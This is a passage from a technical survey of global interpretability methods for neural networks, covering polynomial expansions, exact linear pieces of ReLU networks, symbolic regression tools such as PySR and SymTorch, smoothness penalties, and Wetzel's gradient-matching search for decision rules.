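The digit images have 784 pixels, which make about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. Each pair or triple has separate coefficients for the ten digits and for the different pixel values. Even the formula that stops at pairs is therefore too long to read in full, so a reader would search it for the largest coefficients.

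The other difficulty is that the all-zero input and those close to it are unlike any real record. A real record has exactly one category of each feature, so in the ten-feature example its encoding always contains ten ones. But the single and pair coefficients come from inputs with at most two ones. Such an input might describe a person with an occupation and an education but no age group, marital status or any other feature. The training data contained no inputs like this, so the network's outputs for them could be almost arbitrary.

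The complete polynomial remains exact on real records because its longer terms correct for the network's behavior at these strange inputs. Shortening the formula removes that correction.

A formula that stops at pairs of categories can miss a hidden unit's effect entirely. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight of 1 from one particular category of each of the ten features, a constant of −8 and an output weight of 1. It adds 2 to the logit when a record has all ten of these categories, 1 when it has nine, and 0 when it has eight or fewer, so every coefficient for a product of up to eight categories is zero. The unit's whole effect is in the ten products of nine categories, each with a coefficient of 1, and the one product of all ten, with a coefficient of −8.

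Zamuner and De Los Rios acknowledge that the all-zero input is invalid. They also shift their coefficients to average zero over each feature's categories, which moves as much of the pair terms as possible into the single terms. This makes the single terms more informative, but it can't recover products that the analyst never computed.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) instead starts from one real input, masks all of its features, and applies the same alternating sums as it restores them. The resulting terms reproduce the network's output on every masked version of that input. The paper sets out to prove that a well-trained network usually needs only a few of these terms. If so, the formula for one input could be short, but it would still be local, and someone has to choose what value a masked feature takes.

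### The best polynomial for Gaussian inputs

The powers of a real-valued feature such as age are all distinct, so an exact polynomial would usually have infinitely many terms. Belrose and Rigg instead compute the best polynomial approximation in the least-squares sense, whose coefficients depend on averages over the fitting distribution. One would normally estimate these averages by running the network on many inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, they showed how to compute the averages directly from the weights if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several features.

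For the linear formula, the derivation has only a few steps. A weighted sum of Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, so each hidden unit receives a bell-shaped input whose mean and variance follow from the weights. A result known as Stein's lemma then gives the covariance between the unit's output and any feature. It equals the covariance between the unit's weighted sum and that feature, multiplied by the average slope of the nonlinear function. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is just the share of inputs that switch it on. Call this share πᵢ. Put into the least-squares solution for a single Gaussian distribution, the expression simplifies to

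βⱼ = Σ vᵢ wᵢⱼ πᵢ

Each hidden unit multiplies its incoming weight from a feature by its outgoing weight and by the fraction of inputs for which the unit is on, and the sum of these products is the feature's coefficient. The covariances between features cancel. If the network doesn't use feature j, all the weights wᵢⱼ are zero and so is the feature's coefficient, however strongly the feature correlates with others. Least-squares fits on ordinary data or on a mixture of several Gaussian distributions don't have this property.

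The coefficients are exact for Gaussian inputs, but the formula only approximates the network. For a single ReLU unit with one standard Gaussian input (mean 0, variance 1), the best linear formula is about 0.40 + 0.5x, with an R² of 0.73. The best quadratic formula is about 0.20 + 0.5x + 0.20x², with an R² of 0.97.

| x | ReLU | Best linear formula | Best quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
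| −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The quadratic is close where most inputs lie. At x = −4 it is badly wrong, and it rises as x falls further, but only about one Gaussian input in 16,000 is that far from zero in either direction, so the error barely lowers R².

Belrose and Rigg derived quadratic formulas for a digit-recognising network partly from its weights and partly by fitting. A quadratic in 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and products, and the matrix of their covariances has about 95 billion entries. To avoid this matrix, the researchers first assumed that the pixels were independent standard Gaussians, which let them compute coefficients from the weights. They then adjusted these coefficients on artificial digits by gradient descent, a step-by-step fitting procedure. The adjusted formulas explained over 95% of the variance.

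They also followed the network through training. Over the first few hundred steps, both formulas explained a growing share of its output. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the linear formula began to fit much worse, and its fit kept declining until about step 4,000, while the quadratic formula's fit hardly changed. A linear explanation can therefore be accurate early in training and out of date soon after.

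Altering the images gave more convincing evidence than the R² that the linear formulas had identified information the network needs, even though they did not reproduce its outputs as closely as the quadratics did. The linear formulas for the ten digits depend on only ten directions in the space of 784 pixels, each a weighted combination of pixels. Removing the four most important directions from every image brought the network's accuracy below 50%. With all ten removed, the network did little better than guessing, although people could still read the digits.

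The method's usefulness for tabular data depends largely on the features. The Gaussian assumption takes only means and covariances from the dataset, which Belrose and Rigg see as an advantage because the formula cannot adapt to the dataset's other peculiarities. But a column that records whether someone is married contains only zeros and ones, while a Gaussian version of it would include values such as 0.4 and −0.2. For such cases, they recommend starting from the computed coefficients and continuing with gradient descent on more suitable inputs. This is sensible, but it brings back the fitting that the method was meant to replace. They also regard quadratics as the practical limit for large networks, so if the best quadratic is poor, their approach offers little else.

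### Expanding every layer in powers

The Gaussian method handles one hidden layer at a time. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) turns a network with any number of hidden layers into a polynomial. It replaces each unit's nonlinear function with the first few terms of its Taylor series around zero. For the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1, these terms could be u − u³/3. The first layer's outputs then become polynomials in the features. The next layer adds these polynomials together and expands the result again, and the process repeats up to the logits.

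Multiplying out third-order expansions in four hidden layers would give products of up to 81 factors, so Morala and colleagues discard all products above a chosen order, usually three, at every layer.

The expansion is accurate only when the weighted sums inside the network are close to zero. For a weighted sum of 0.5, the hyperbolic tangent and its two-term expansion are both 0.46 to two decimal places. For a weighted sum of 2, the true value is 0.96, but the two-term expansion gives −0.67. Adding the next term makes the approximation worse, giving 3.6.

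To prevent this, Morala and colleagues scale all features to lie between −1 and 1, and train the network so that the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit add up to 1. In a test on artificial data, the polynomial closely matched a network trained under this limit but not one trained without it. The limit also slowed learning. So the method is mainly useful for networks designed with it in mind, and it may not work on existing ones.

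Their classification test used the Covertype data, in which each of 581,012 patches of forest has 54 features and one of seven types of tree cover. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units and classified 71.7% of unseen patches correctly. The table compares its predictions with those of the polynomials.

| Highest order of product | Terms per forest type | Share of patches on which formula and network agree |
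|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 29,260 | 0.953 |

The longest formula is the least faithful to the network. Morala and colleagues attribute this to the expansion, whose error grows faster at higher orders once a weighted sum leaves the range where the expansion is accurate. Perhaps more surprisingly, the linear formula in the first row agrees with the network on 99.3% of patches. The network's decisions must have been almost linear, despite its three hidden layers, which is why such a short formula can reproduce them.

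Similarly, in their simulations, networks with two other activation functions were often easier to imitate than those with the hyperbolic tangent. But these networks had also failed to learn the data properly, so high fidelity to them isn't much of an achievement.

The forest formulas helped reveal a fault in the network, which never predicted aspen. Elevation had a negative coefficient for aspen, although aspen typically grows on high plains and mountains.

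### Exact linear pieces

A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so it needs no series expansion. Each hidden unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, we can write the logit as a linear formula of the input features.

A small invented network, again with E for years of education and H for weekly hours, makes this concrete:

z = −2 + 0.2·ReLU(E − 12) + 0.1·ReLU(4(E − 12) + (H − 40) − 20)

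| First unit | Second unit | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | z = −2 |
| on | off | z = −2 + 0.2(E − 12) |
| off | on | z = −4 + 0.4(E − 12) + 0.1(H − 40) |
| on | on | z = −4 + 0.6(E − 12) + 0.1(H − 40) |

The second formula applies to a person with fourteen years of education and a 45-hour week, so an extra hour doesn't change the logit. The last formula applies to someone with sixteen years of education and a 60-hour week, and each extra hour adds 0.1 to the logit.

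In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that the inputs sharing a pattern of on and off units form a convex region with flat sides, and gave explicit expressions for the region and its formula. Their method, OpenBox, runs each training record through the network, identifies which units are on, and computes the linear formula for each new pattern. Unlike LIME's local formulas, these match the network exactly and are the same for all inputs in a region.

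A network with N ReLU units could have up to 2ᴺ patterns, though the records usually reach far fewer. Chu and colleagues found 266 of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns in a network with 22 hidden units, and 78 and 23 of 1,024 in two image classifiers with ten hidden units each. These counts include only the regions that contain training records, so a new record may fall in a region that isn't on the list, in which case OpenBox can compute the missing formula.

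Sometimes one region contains nearly all the inputs, so a single linear formula describes the network on nearly all of them. When Chu and colleagues trained a network to tell coats from pullovers, with its weights limited to non-negative and mostly small values, one region contained 98% of the 8,000 training images. The limits barely changed the network's accuracy.

Larger networks usually have too many linear pieces for a list of formulas to be useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted the patterns in two ReLU layers of a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Across 220,738 samples, it found 67,313 patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second. The second layer therefore needs about one linear formula for every 1.5 samples, so a list of exact formulas would be almost as long as a list of the samples. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting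 Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved that even counting the pieces is #P-hard for networks with just one hidden layer. That is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

The length of an exact formula depends as much on the operations it may use as on the network. For example, a network might take ten yes-or-no warning signs, each written as 0 or 1, and compute the logit ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(s − 3), where s is the number of signs present. The logit is 1 when there are at least three signs and 0 otherwise. OpenBox would describe this network with three linear pieces. The exact polynomial needs 968 terms, each a product of at least three signs, because it can only add and multiply individual signs and cannot compare their number with three.

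## Searching for a formula by symbolic regression

In symbolic regression, the analyst chooses the permitted operations, and an automatic search combines them into formulas that reproduce the network's outputs, without fixing their shape in advance.

### How PySR searches

PySR is an open-source symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer, and Tan and colleagues built their SymTorch package on it. It stores each formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and features or constants at the tips. In the invented income network, the logit is close to e·(0.25 + 0.03h) − 2, where e is years of education beyond twelve and h is weekly hours beyond forty. The tree has four operations and five tips, so its complexity is nine nodes. Multiplying out the bracket gives the same function with eleven nodes, so complexity depends on how a formula is written. Users can also make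 some operations count as more than one node. SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three nodes by default.

The search starts with several separate populations of formulas. In each population, PySR holds tournaments. It draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and ranks them by a fitness score that combines accuracy and simplicity. The fittest formula usually wins, but a weaker one can also win. PySR then copies the winner and alters the copy in one of two ways.

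- **Mutation** changes, adds or removes a node. For example, a multiplication sign may become a plus sign.
- **Crossover** swaps branches between two formulas. If the constant 0.5 in −2 + 0.5e changes places with the whole of 1 + 0.03h, the result is −2 + (1 + 0.03h)e. This formula contains an interaction that neither parent had.

PySR keeps or discards the altered copy with a probability that depends on its fitness. After each round, it may simplify formulas, for instance by turning x + x + x into 3x, and tune their constants. Tuning is essential because a formula with the right shape can fit badly when its constants are wrong. If the 0.03 in the income formula were 0.3, the logit for sixteen years of education and sixty hours would be 23, while the network's is 1.45. Without tuning, the search would probably discard this shape. Formulas also occasionally move between populations.

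### Choosing from the Pareto front

PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. The Pareto front consists of the recorded formulas that are more accurate than every simpler one. For the four people in the income example, a search limited to addition and multiplication could return the following front.

| Nodes | Formula for the logit | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
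| 1 | −0.87 | 1.93 | – |
| 3 | e − 2.87 | 1.64 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −1.95 + 0.54e | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 7 | −1.65 + 0.039eh | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 9 | −1.95 + e(0.22 + 0.031h) | 0.001 | 2.4 |

The linear formula fitted earlier, −2.59 + 0.54e + 0.065h, also has nine nodes, but its error is 0.36. It isn't on the front because the seven-node formula is both simpler and more accurate.

The last column is the score that PySR uses to recommend one formula:

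score = −log(loss / previous loss) / (nodes − previous nodes)

Here "previous" means the next simpler formula on the front. The score is higher when each added node cuts the error by a larger proportion. The nine-node formula scores highest because its two extra nodes cut the error by a factor of more than a hundred. But an eleven-node formula can fit all four people exactly, which would make its score infinite. With four adjustable constants for only four people, that exact fit is no evidence that the formula works for other inputs, so the formulas on the front need to be checked on inputs that the search did not use.

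Tan and colleagues give a real example from a network that predicts how particles move under an inverse-square force. They searched for a formula for one output of the part of the network that processes pairs of particles. From one node to nine, the loss hardly moved, from 0.0888 to 0.0877, although the formulas along the way used different features. It then fell to 0.0260 at sixteen nodes, 0.0128 at eighteen and 0.0125 at twenty. PySR recommended the eighteen-node formula, which apart from constants is

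m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, Δx and Δy are the separations, and r is the distance. This is the inverse-square force measured along one direction, since dividing a separation by r leaves only its direction. The sixteen-node formula, which gives Δx and Δy equal weight, has a score of 0.34 against the winner's 0.35. The search also had help: the researchers supplied Δx, Δy and r instead of the raw coordinates.

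The score can also pass over the formula that a reader would want. In another test, Tan and colleagues had a small language model multiply three-digit numbers and searched for a formula for its answers. The correct product, x₀x₁, was on the front, but the recommended formula was

x₁ · (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

They interpret such results as mostly correct arithmetic with some systematic error. However, the sine of a three-digit whole number looks almost random, so the extra sine term may just fit scattered wrong answers. PySR users should look at the whole Pareto front, not only the recommended formula.

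### Replacing the search with gradient descent

Alaa and van der Schaar fit their symbolic metamodels by gradient descent instead of evolving trees. A metamodel gives each feature, and the product of each pair of features, its own curve. Every curve is a Meijer G-function, which is an integral of xˢ multiplied by a ratio of gamma functions (a continuous version of factorials). Different parameter values give most familiar functions, such as exp(−x) and log(1 + x), as well as Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves. Gradient descent can adjust the parameters because they are real numbers.

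The algorithm queries the model at inputs drawn uniformly at random from the feature cube and minimises the squared difference between the formula's output and the model's. If the resulting formula is not in the permitted class, such as algebraic expressions, the algorithm tries small changes to the parameters. If that also fails, it substitutes a polynomial approximation.

Alaa and van der Schaar first tested the method on known functions of one variable, comparing it with gplearn, another symbolic regression program.

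| True function | Metamodel | R² | gplearn's formula | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x) | x^0.000004 · exp(−2.99x) | 0.999 | x² − 1.9x + 0.9 | 0.970 |
| x/(x + 1)² | x/(x + 1)² | 0.999 | 0.7x/(x² + 0.9x + 0.75) | 0.981 |
| Bessel function J₀(10√x) | Modified Bessel function of order 0.0003 with an imaginary argument | 0.999 | −x(x − 0.773) | 0.116 |

The metamodels fit better than gplearn's formulas, but those formulas contain only arithmetic operations. The difference in fit may therefore be due as much to gplearn's narrower choice of operations as to a weaker search.

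They also trained neural networks on three artificial datasets with ten features each and used the metamodels to rank the features for individual records. The rankings were competitive with those of specialised methods. Their medical example used data on 2,000 breast cancer patients, with five features each, but it explained boosted decision trees rather than a neural network.

Alaa and van der Schaar's paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer doubted that combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners, and asked for a systematic way to trade simplicity against accuracy. In their published reply, Alaa and van der Schaar wrote that such functions are common in physics and materials science, that the cancer formula had the same form in all five runs, and that symbolic regression had taken 3.5 times as long as their method.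 The reviewer raised the paper's rating but kept some reservations about interpretability. The main shortcomings listed in the summary of the reviews were the limited evaluation and the case for calling the models "interpretable".

The reviewer's objection was reasonable because even in the successful Bessel example, a reader has to know that an order of 0.0003 should be read as zero and that the imaginary argument turns one kind of Bessel function into another.

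The formula can also get too long. With one curve for each feature and each pair of features, ten features need 55 curves. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) proposes symbolic pursuit to shorten the formula. This method applies each G-function to a weighted sum of all the features, much like the additive index model described earlier. The algorithm adds terms one at a time, fitting each new term to what the earlier ones leave unexplained and then readjusting the earlier terms. It stops when the fit is good enough.

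Gradient descent cannot freely change the four whole numbers that set how many gamma functions a G-function contains. The functions exp(−x) and log(1 + x) need different settings of these numbers, so a fit with only one setting may never reach both. Crabbe and colleagues found five settings that cover most familiar functions, and symbolic pursuit tries all five for every term.

They tested it on neural networks trained on five small regression datasets, with five random splits of each. The average R² between the formula's outputs and the network's ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, and every formula had one to three terms. Fidelity was therefore high, but some of the networks were weak. The wine quality network had an R² of only 0.18 against the recorded values, so it may have been easy to imitate.

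The formulas could still be unfamiliar. In a worked example for wine, neither of the two G-functions reduced to a recognisable function. Crabbe and colleagues therefore approximated them around one wine with a linear formula, and then with a quadratic one to find interactions. These approximations are again local explanations, although they are derived from a global formula.

*Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili, 2023) argues that trained G-functions almost never take a familiar form. The paper uses five recognisable families instead: cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms, and fractions with a quadratic denominator. Each formula is a tree with three layers. Each feature passes through one or more of these functions, the middle nodes add the results, and each sum passes through another function before the final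 addition. An evolutionary search chooses the connections and function families, while gradient descent sets the parameters.

Unlike the metamodels of Alaa and van der Schaar, this structure can express a product of three positive features exactly, as exp(log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃). Symbolic pursuit can build x₁x₂ from squares of weighted sums, as the xNN did, using three terms, so Abroshan and colleagues seem to be wrong when they claim that it cannot represent even this product. In their experiments, the new method correctly identified an exponential function and outperformed the earlier metamodels. Changing the set of families made little difference.

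### One expression for each layer

The methods so far look only at a network's final output. SRNet, from Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, searches for an expression for every layer at once. It approximates the outputs of layer i by

hᵢ = wᵢ · fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ

Here fᵢ is a single expression shared by all units in the layer, while wᵢ and bᵢ contain a separate scale and shift for each unit. An evolutionary search finds the expressions, and a numerical optimiser sets the scales and shifts. The fitness function adds up the errors at the hidden layers and the final output.

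This shape is restrictive because every approximated unit in the first layer is a scaled and shifted copy of a single number, f₀(x). Later layers can therefore depend on the features only through that number, so an SRNet formula represents a network well only if one combination of features determines the network's whole output.

On regression problems, Luo and colleagues found expressions that closely approximated most of the networks. One network had learned 2 sin(x)·cos(y) from inputs between −1 and 1. The final formula for it was 1.69 sin(x) − 0.01y + 0.002, which barely depends on y. The search failed to find sin(x)·cos(y), even though the restriction allowed it as f₀.

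For classifiers, SRNet fits its expressions near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It draws random points across the range of the training data, queries the network and keeps the 1,000 points with the smallest value of

Σ |pₖ − 1/C|

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k and C is the number of classes. With two classes, this selects probabilities close to one half. Like cross-entropy, it concentrates the fit on borderline cases, and the resulting formula may be poor elsewhere.

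With three or more classes, the measure can select the wrong points. A point with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lies exactly on the boundary between two classes and has a value of 0.67. SRNet would treat a point with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 as closer to the boundary because its value is only 0.53, even though one class is clearly more likely than the others.

Luo and colleagues compared SRNet with LIME and another local method, MAPLE, on five classification datasets, including the Adult census data. All three methods scored 100% on two of the datasets. On the mushroom data, SRNet classified 75.6% of the test points correctly, compared with 93.8% for LIME and 98.2% for MAPLE. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the data's 22 features, because 1,000 points are very sparse in that many dimensions. SRNet's score was identical in all 30 runs, which suggests that the search kept producing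 equally crude solutions.

The mushroom formula was short. It added the values for root type and population, subtracted those for gill colour and stalk shape, and gave all four the same weight. These features are categories, so adding their code numbers makes sense only if the codes have a meaningful order. One-hot encoding would have avoided this problem.

### SymTorch and local formulas

SymTorch applies PySR to a whole network or to any part of one. It records the inputs and outputs of the chosen part, then searches for a separate formula for each output. Users can replace the original part with a formula and continue training the rest of the network.

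Symbolic regression works well when a short formula exists and there are few inputs. Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict the temperature along a rod from position x and time t, with the heat equation built into its training. They queried the network at 5,000 random points. Within about five minutes on a desktop-class chip, the search returned sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t). The exact solution is sin(3.142x)·exp(−1.974t).

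Separate formulas for a classifier's class probabilities can give values that fall outside the range 0 to 1 or don't add up to 1. Searching for formulas for the logits instead, and then applying the sigmoid or softmax, avoids this.

When no short formula fits the whole network, SymTorch offers SLIME, the variant of LIME mentioned earlier, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025. It searches for a formula s that minimises

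Σ π(z)·[f(z) − s(z)]² + M·Σ [f(z) − s(z)]²

where f is the network's output.

The first sum runs over artificial inputs z, which SLIME draws from a Gaussian distribution around x*, the input being explained. Each has LIME's distance weight, π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²). The second sum runs over the J real records nearest to x*, which all have the same weight, M. The analyst can raise M to fit the formula more closely to combinations of features that actually occur. J also controls how local the explanation is, because the spread of the Gaussian depends on the variance among these neighbours.

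The width σ must be chosen carefully when there are many features, because distances grow with the number of features. If σ² equals the Gaussian's variance for each feature, an artificial input has an average weight of 3^(−d/2) for d features. That is about 1/80 with eight features and practically zero with sixty, so with sixty the formula would in effect be fitted only to the real neighbours.

In their comparison with LIME, Tan and colleagues used 500 artificial inputs and 10 to 100 neighbours, depending on dataset size. On the Pima diabetes data, SLIME's formulas agreed with the network's class on at least 97% of nearby inputs at each of the five points, while LIME's agreement ranged from 0% to 91%. However, LIME ran with its default settings, which may not suit such small neighbourhoods.

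Better than LIME does not always mean good. On the two regression datasets, SLIME's R² was negative at four of the ten points, so its formula was worse there than a constant. One of these formulas, for California house prices, was

−0.36 · (average rooms) + 1.43 · (median income) / (average occupants)

The formula looks sensible, but its R² in the neighbourhood was −0.17. The classification results include a similar case. For one point in the German credit data, SLIME's formula matched the network's probabilities almost exactly at the point itself but agreed with the network's class on only 5% of the inputs around it. Such a formula is no use for predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

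### Why imitation fails, and smoother networks

On real data, symbolic regression often produces formulas that imitate the network poorly. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, attribute this to a mismatch in smoothness, since ordinary networks can respond very sharply to small changes in their inputs, while short formulas tend to vary gently. On California house prices, a standard network's output had an average slope of 34.9, compared with 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the data.

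Their remedy is to train a smoother network before imitating it. They add a penalty to its training loss:

loss = mean squared error + λ · average of ‖J‖²

J is the Jacobian, the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to each feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is taken over training records, so the network's output can still change sharply where there are no data. They also tried a Lipschitz penalty, which restrains the weights to limit how fast the output can change anywhere.

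Dhar and colleagues tested both penalties on 20 regression datasets, with 50 trials each, and used gplearn to find formulas that imitate the networks. They did not test classifiers. The table shows some of the results for the Jacobian penalty.

| Dataset | R² of formula, standard network | R² of formula, smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle power plant | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.345 | 0.387 |
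| mu284 | 0.437 | 0.673 |
| FIFA | 0.111 | 0.335 |
| Cholesterol | 0.007 | 0.214 |

The average R² rose on every dataset, but the median gain was only about 0.03. The Lipschitz penalty helped slightly less overall. Dhar and colleagues present R² as predictive accuracy, so these figures seem to measure agreement with the recorded values rather than fidelity.

Part of the gain may also come from extra attempts, because Dhar and colleagues tried eight values of λ in each trial and kept the one that did best on the training data, while the standard network had no such setting. The searches also ran for only ten generations and used only the four arithmetic operations, so some of the low scores may be due more to the search than to the networks.

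A more basic objection, if the aim is explanation, is that the penalty changes the network. On the California data, a moderate penalty (λ = 0.3) reduced the network's own R² from 0.77 to 0.56. A bank that has to explain a network it already uses can't do so with a formula for a smoother and less accurate replacement. The method makes more sense when someone is still designing the network and is willing to give up some accuracy.

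The Jacobian is also an imperfect measure of how hard a network is to imitate with a formula. A steep straight line has a large Jacobian, yet a formula can copy it exactly. The Jacobian penalty flattens such useful trends along with the irregularities.

### Many features, random searches and near-ties

The number of possible formulas grows quickly with the number of features. If the only operations are addition and multiplication, and every constant counts as the same symbol, two features allow about 54,000 trees with nine nodes, and ten features allow about 36 million. With seventeen nodes, the numbers are about 7 billion and 860 trillion. Many of these trees are equivalent, but no search can try more than a tiny share of the larger sets. Alaa and van der Schaar recommend a small to moderate number of features for their gradient-based method as well. An analyst can select a few features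 beforehand, but the formula then cannot show the influence of any feature left out.

Evolutionary searches are random, so a second run may return a different formula. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the errors for some networks still varied widely across 30 runs, even after thousands of generations. Running the search several times is an easy precaution. If a feature appears in only one of ten formulas with similar errors, it would be unwise to conclude much from its presence.

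Near-ties can also occur within a single run. In the particle example, the twenty-node formula was slightly more accurate than the recommended one (a loss of 0.0125 against 0.0128) and differed mainly in adding 0.06 to the mass. Because the correct law is known, we can tell that this addition is not part of it. Networks for income or credit usually have no known law to compare with, and formulas with nearly equal losses may differ in which features matter.

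More runs will not help if the network's output has no short formula, which can happen even when its decisions depend on something simple.

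## Matching the network's gradients instead of its outputs

In the earlier ellipse task, the classifier separates points outside the ellipse, where g = x₁² + 2x₂² is greater than 1, from points inside it. A logit of g − 1 would classify every point correctly, but so would g³ − 1, or any more complicated function of g that is positive exactly when g > 1. A search for a formula that matches the logit has to reproduce both g and the function applied to it, and may miss g if that function has no short formula. Wetzel (2025, *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*) searches for g alone.

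### Why the gradients line up

Let f be the network's logit and φ the distortion, so that f = φ(g). Wetzel assumes that φ is smooth and invertible, so anyone who knows f can recover g and vice versa. The gradient of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes with respect to each feature. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x)

At any one input, φ′ is a single number that multiplies every slope, so it changes the length of the gradient but leaves it on the same line. The table shows this for the logit g³ − 1.

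| x₁ | x₂ | Gradient of g | Gradient of the logit | Either one, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | (13.5, 13.5) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 4) | (54, 108) | (0.45, 0.89) |

The last column is the same for every increasing distortion, however complicated. A decreasing distortion would reverse all the arrows.

### The converse and its assumptions

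The argument is useful only if its converse also holds, meaning that the logit is a function of any formula whose gradient points the same way as the network's at every input. Wetzel's proof constructs φ by moving along a path from one input to another. At each small step, the change in f is φ′ times the change in g, and adding up the steps gives the total change in φ. The proof assumes that f and g have continuous gradients and that the domain is compact (bounded, with its edges included) and simply connected (in one piece, without holes).

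These assumptions do not quite guarantee that the logit is a function of the formula, even when the domain is a rectangle. Suppose an income network ignores education, and its logit is (H − 40)²/100 for people who work more than forty hours a week and twice that for people who work less. On both sides of forty, its gradient points the same way as the gradient of (H − 40)². But that formula gives 100 at both thirty and fifty hours, while the network's logits are 2 and 1.

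The economists Goldman and Uzawa used the missing condition in 1964. According to the summary of their result in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024), one function depends only on another if their gradients are proportional and each level surface is connected. A level surface is the set of inputs that share one value of the formula. In the example, the surface for the value 100 is not connected, because it has two separate pieces, one at thirty hours and one at fifty.

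### The algorithm

After training the network, Wetzel removes the final sigmoid and works with the logit. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so at p = 0.9999 it is about ten thousand times smaller and numerical errors can swamp it. Without numerical errors, removing the sigmoid would make no difference, because the sigmoid is another increasing distortion.

He then discards every input whose probability is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, arguing that the flat sigmoid suppresses the gradient there. Removing the sigmoid already fixes that problem. A better reason may be that training hardly adjusts the network on inputs it already classifies with near certainty, so its gradients there are less reliable. This leaves only inputs with logits between about −9.2 and 9.2 for fitting the formula.

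For each remaining input, he computes the gradient of the logit and scales it to unit length. This step leaves the network unchanged, unlike the penalty that Dhar and colleagues put on the size of the gradients during training.

Matching gradients may work less well on the many existing networks that use ReLUs. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the borders, and Wetzel found that such jumps cause numerical artefacts. He recommends the ELU, which equals exp(u) − 1 for negative inputs and u for positive ones, so its slope changes continuously.

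The search itself uses PySR's evolutionary algorithm with a different loss. For each candidate formula, the program computes the gradient, scales it to length 1 and compares it with the network's. If u and v are the two scaled gradients, their squared difference is

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The average over all inputs is 2 minus twice the average cosine. It is 0 when all the directions agree, 2 when they are all at right angles and 4 when they are all opposite. For the ellipse network, the candidate x₁² + x₂² has a scaled gradient of (0.71, 0.71) at the point (1, 1), where the network's is (0.45, 0.89). The cosine is 0.95, so this point contributes 0.10 to the sum before averaging.

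This loss depends on the units of the features. In the earlier income network, the slopes for someone with sixteen years of education and a sixty-hour week are 0.85 per year and 0.12 per hour. A formula that rises with education and leaves out hours has a loss of 0.02 for this person. If the dataset recorded minutes instead of hours, the loss would be 0.000006, and adding working time to the formula would barely reduce it. It therefore makes sense to put all features on comparable scales first.

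### Six decision rules

Wetzel tested the method on artificial data for which he knew the rule. Each of the first six experiments used 10,000 points with 1% noise and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ELU units. The search could use the four arithmetic operations, sines and exponentials, in formulas of up to 30 nodes. For comparison, he ran the same search directly on the labels, an approach he calls symbolic classification.

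| Experiment | Rule behind the labels | Formula found from the gradients | Did symbolic classification find the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | yes |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ | no |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | yes |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃ (rescaled) | yes |
| 5 | x₁ · exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ · exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) | no |
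| 6 | x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] > 1 | x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] | no |

Wetzel counts experiments 1, 3, 4 and 5 as recovering the rule's exact form, and 2 and 6 as good approximations.

Dividing the linear formula in experiment 2 by 0.712 and squaring it gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the rule, even though the linear formula looks wrong. (The paper prints the formula as −0.712x₁ + x₂, but only a plus sign gives this square.) Squaring is invertible only where the linear formula keeps the same sign, for example where both features are positive. When both are positive, the slope of the true quantity in x₁ is always between 0.67 and 0.75 times its slope in x₂, so a constant ratio of 0.712 fits well. The linear formula would fail at (−3, −3), because the rule puts this point in the same class as (3, 3) but the formula gives the two points opposite values.

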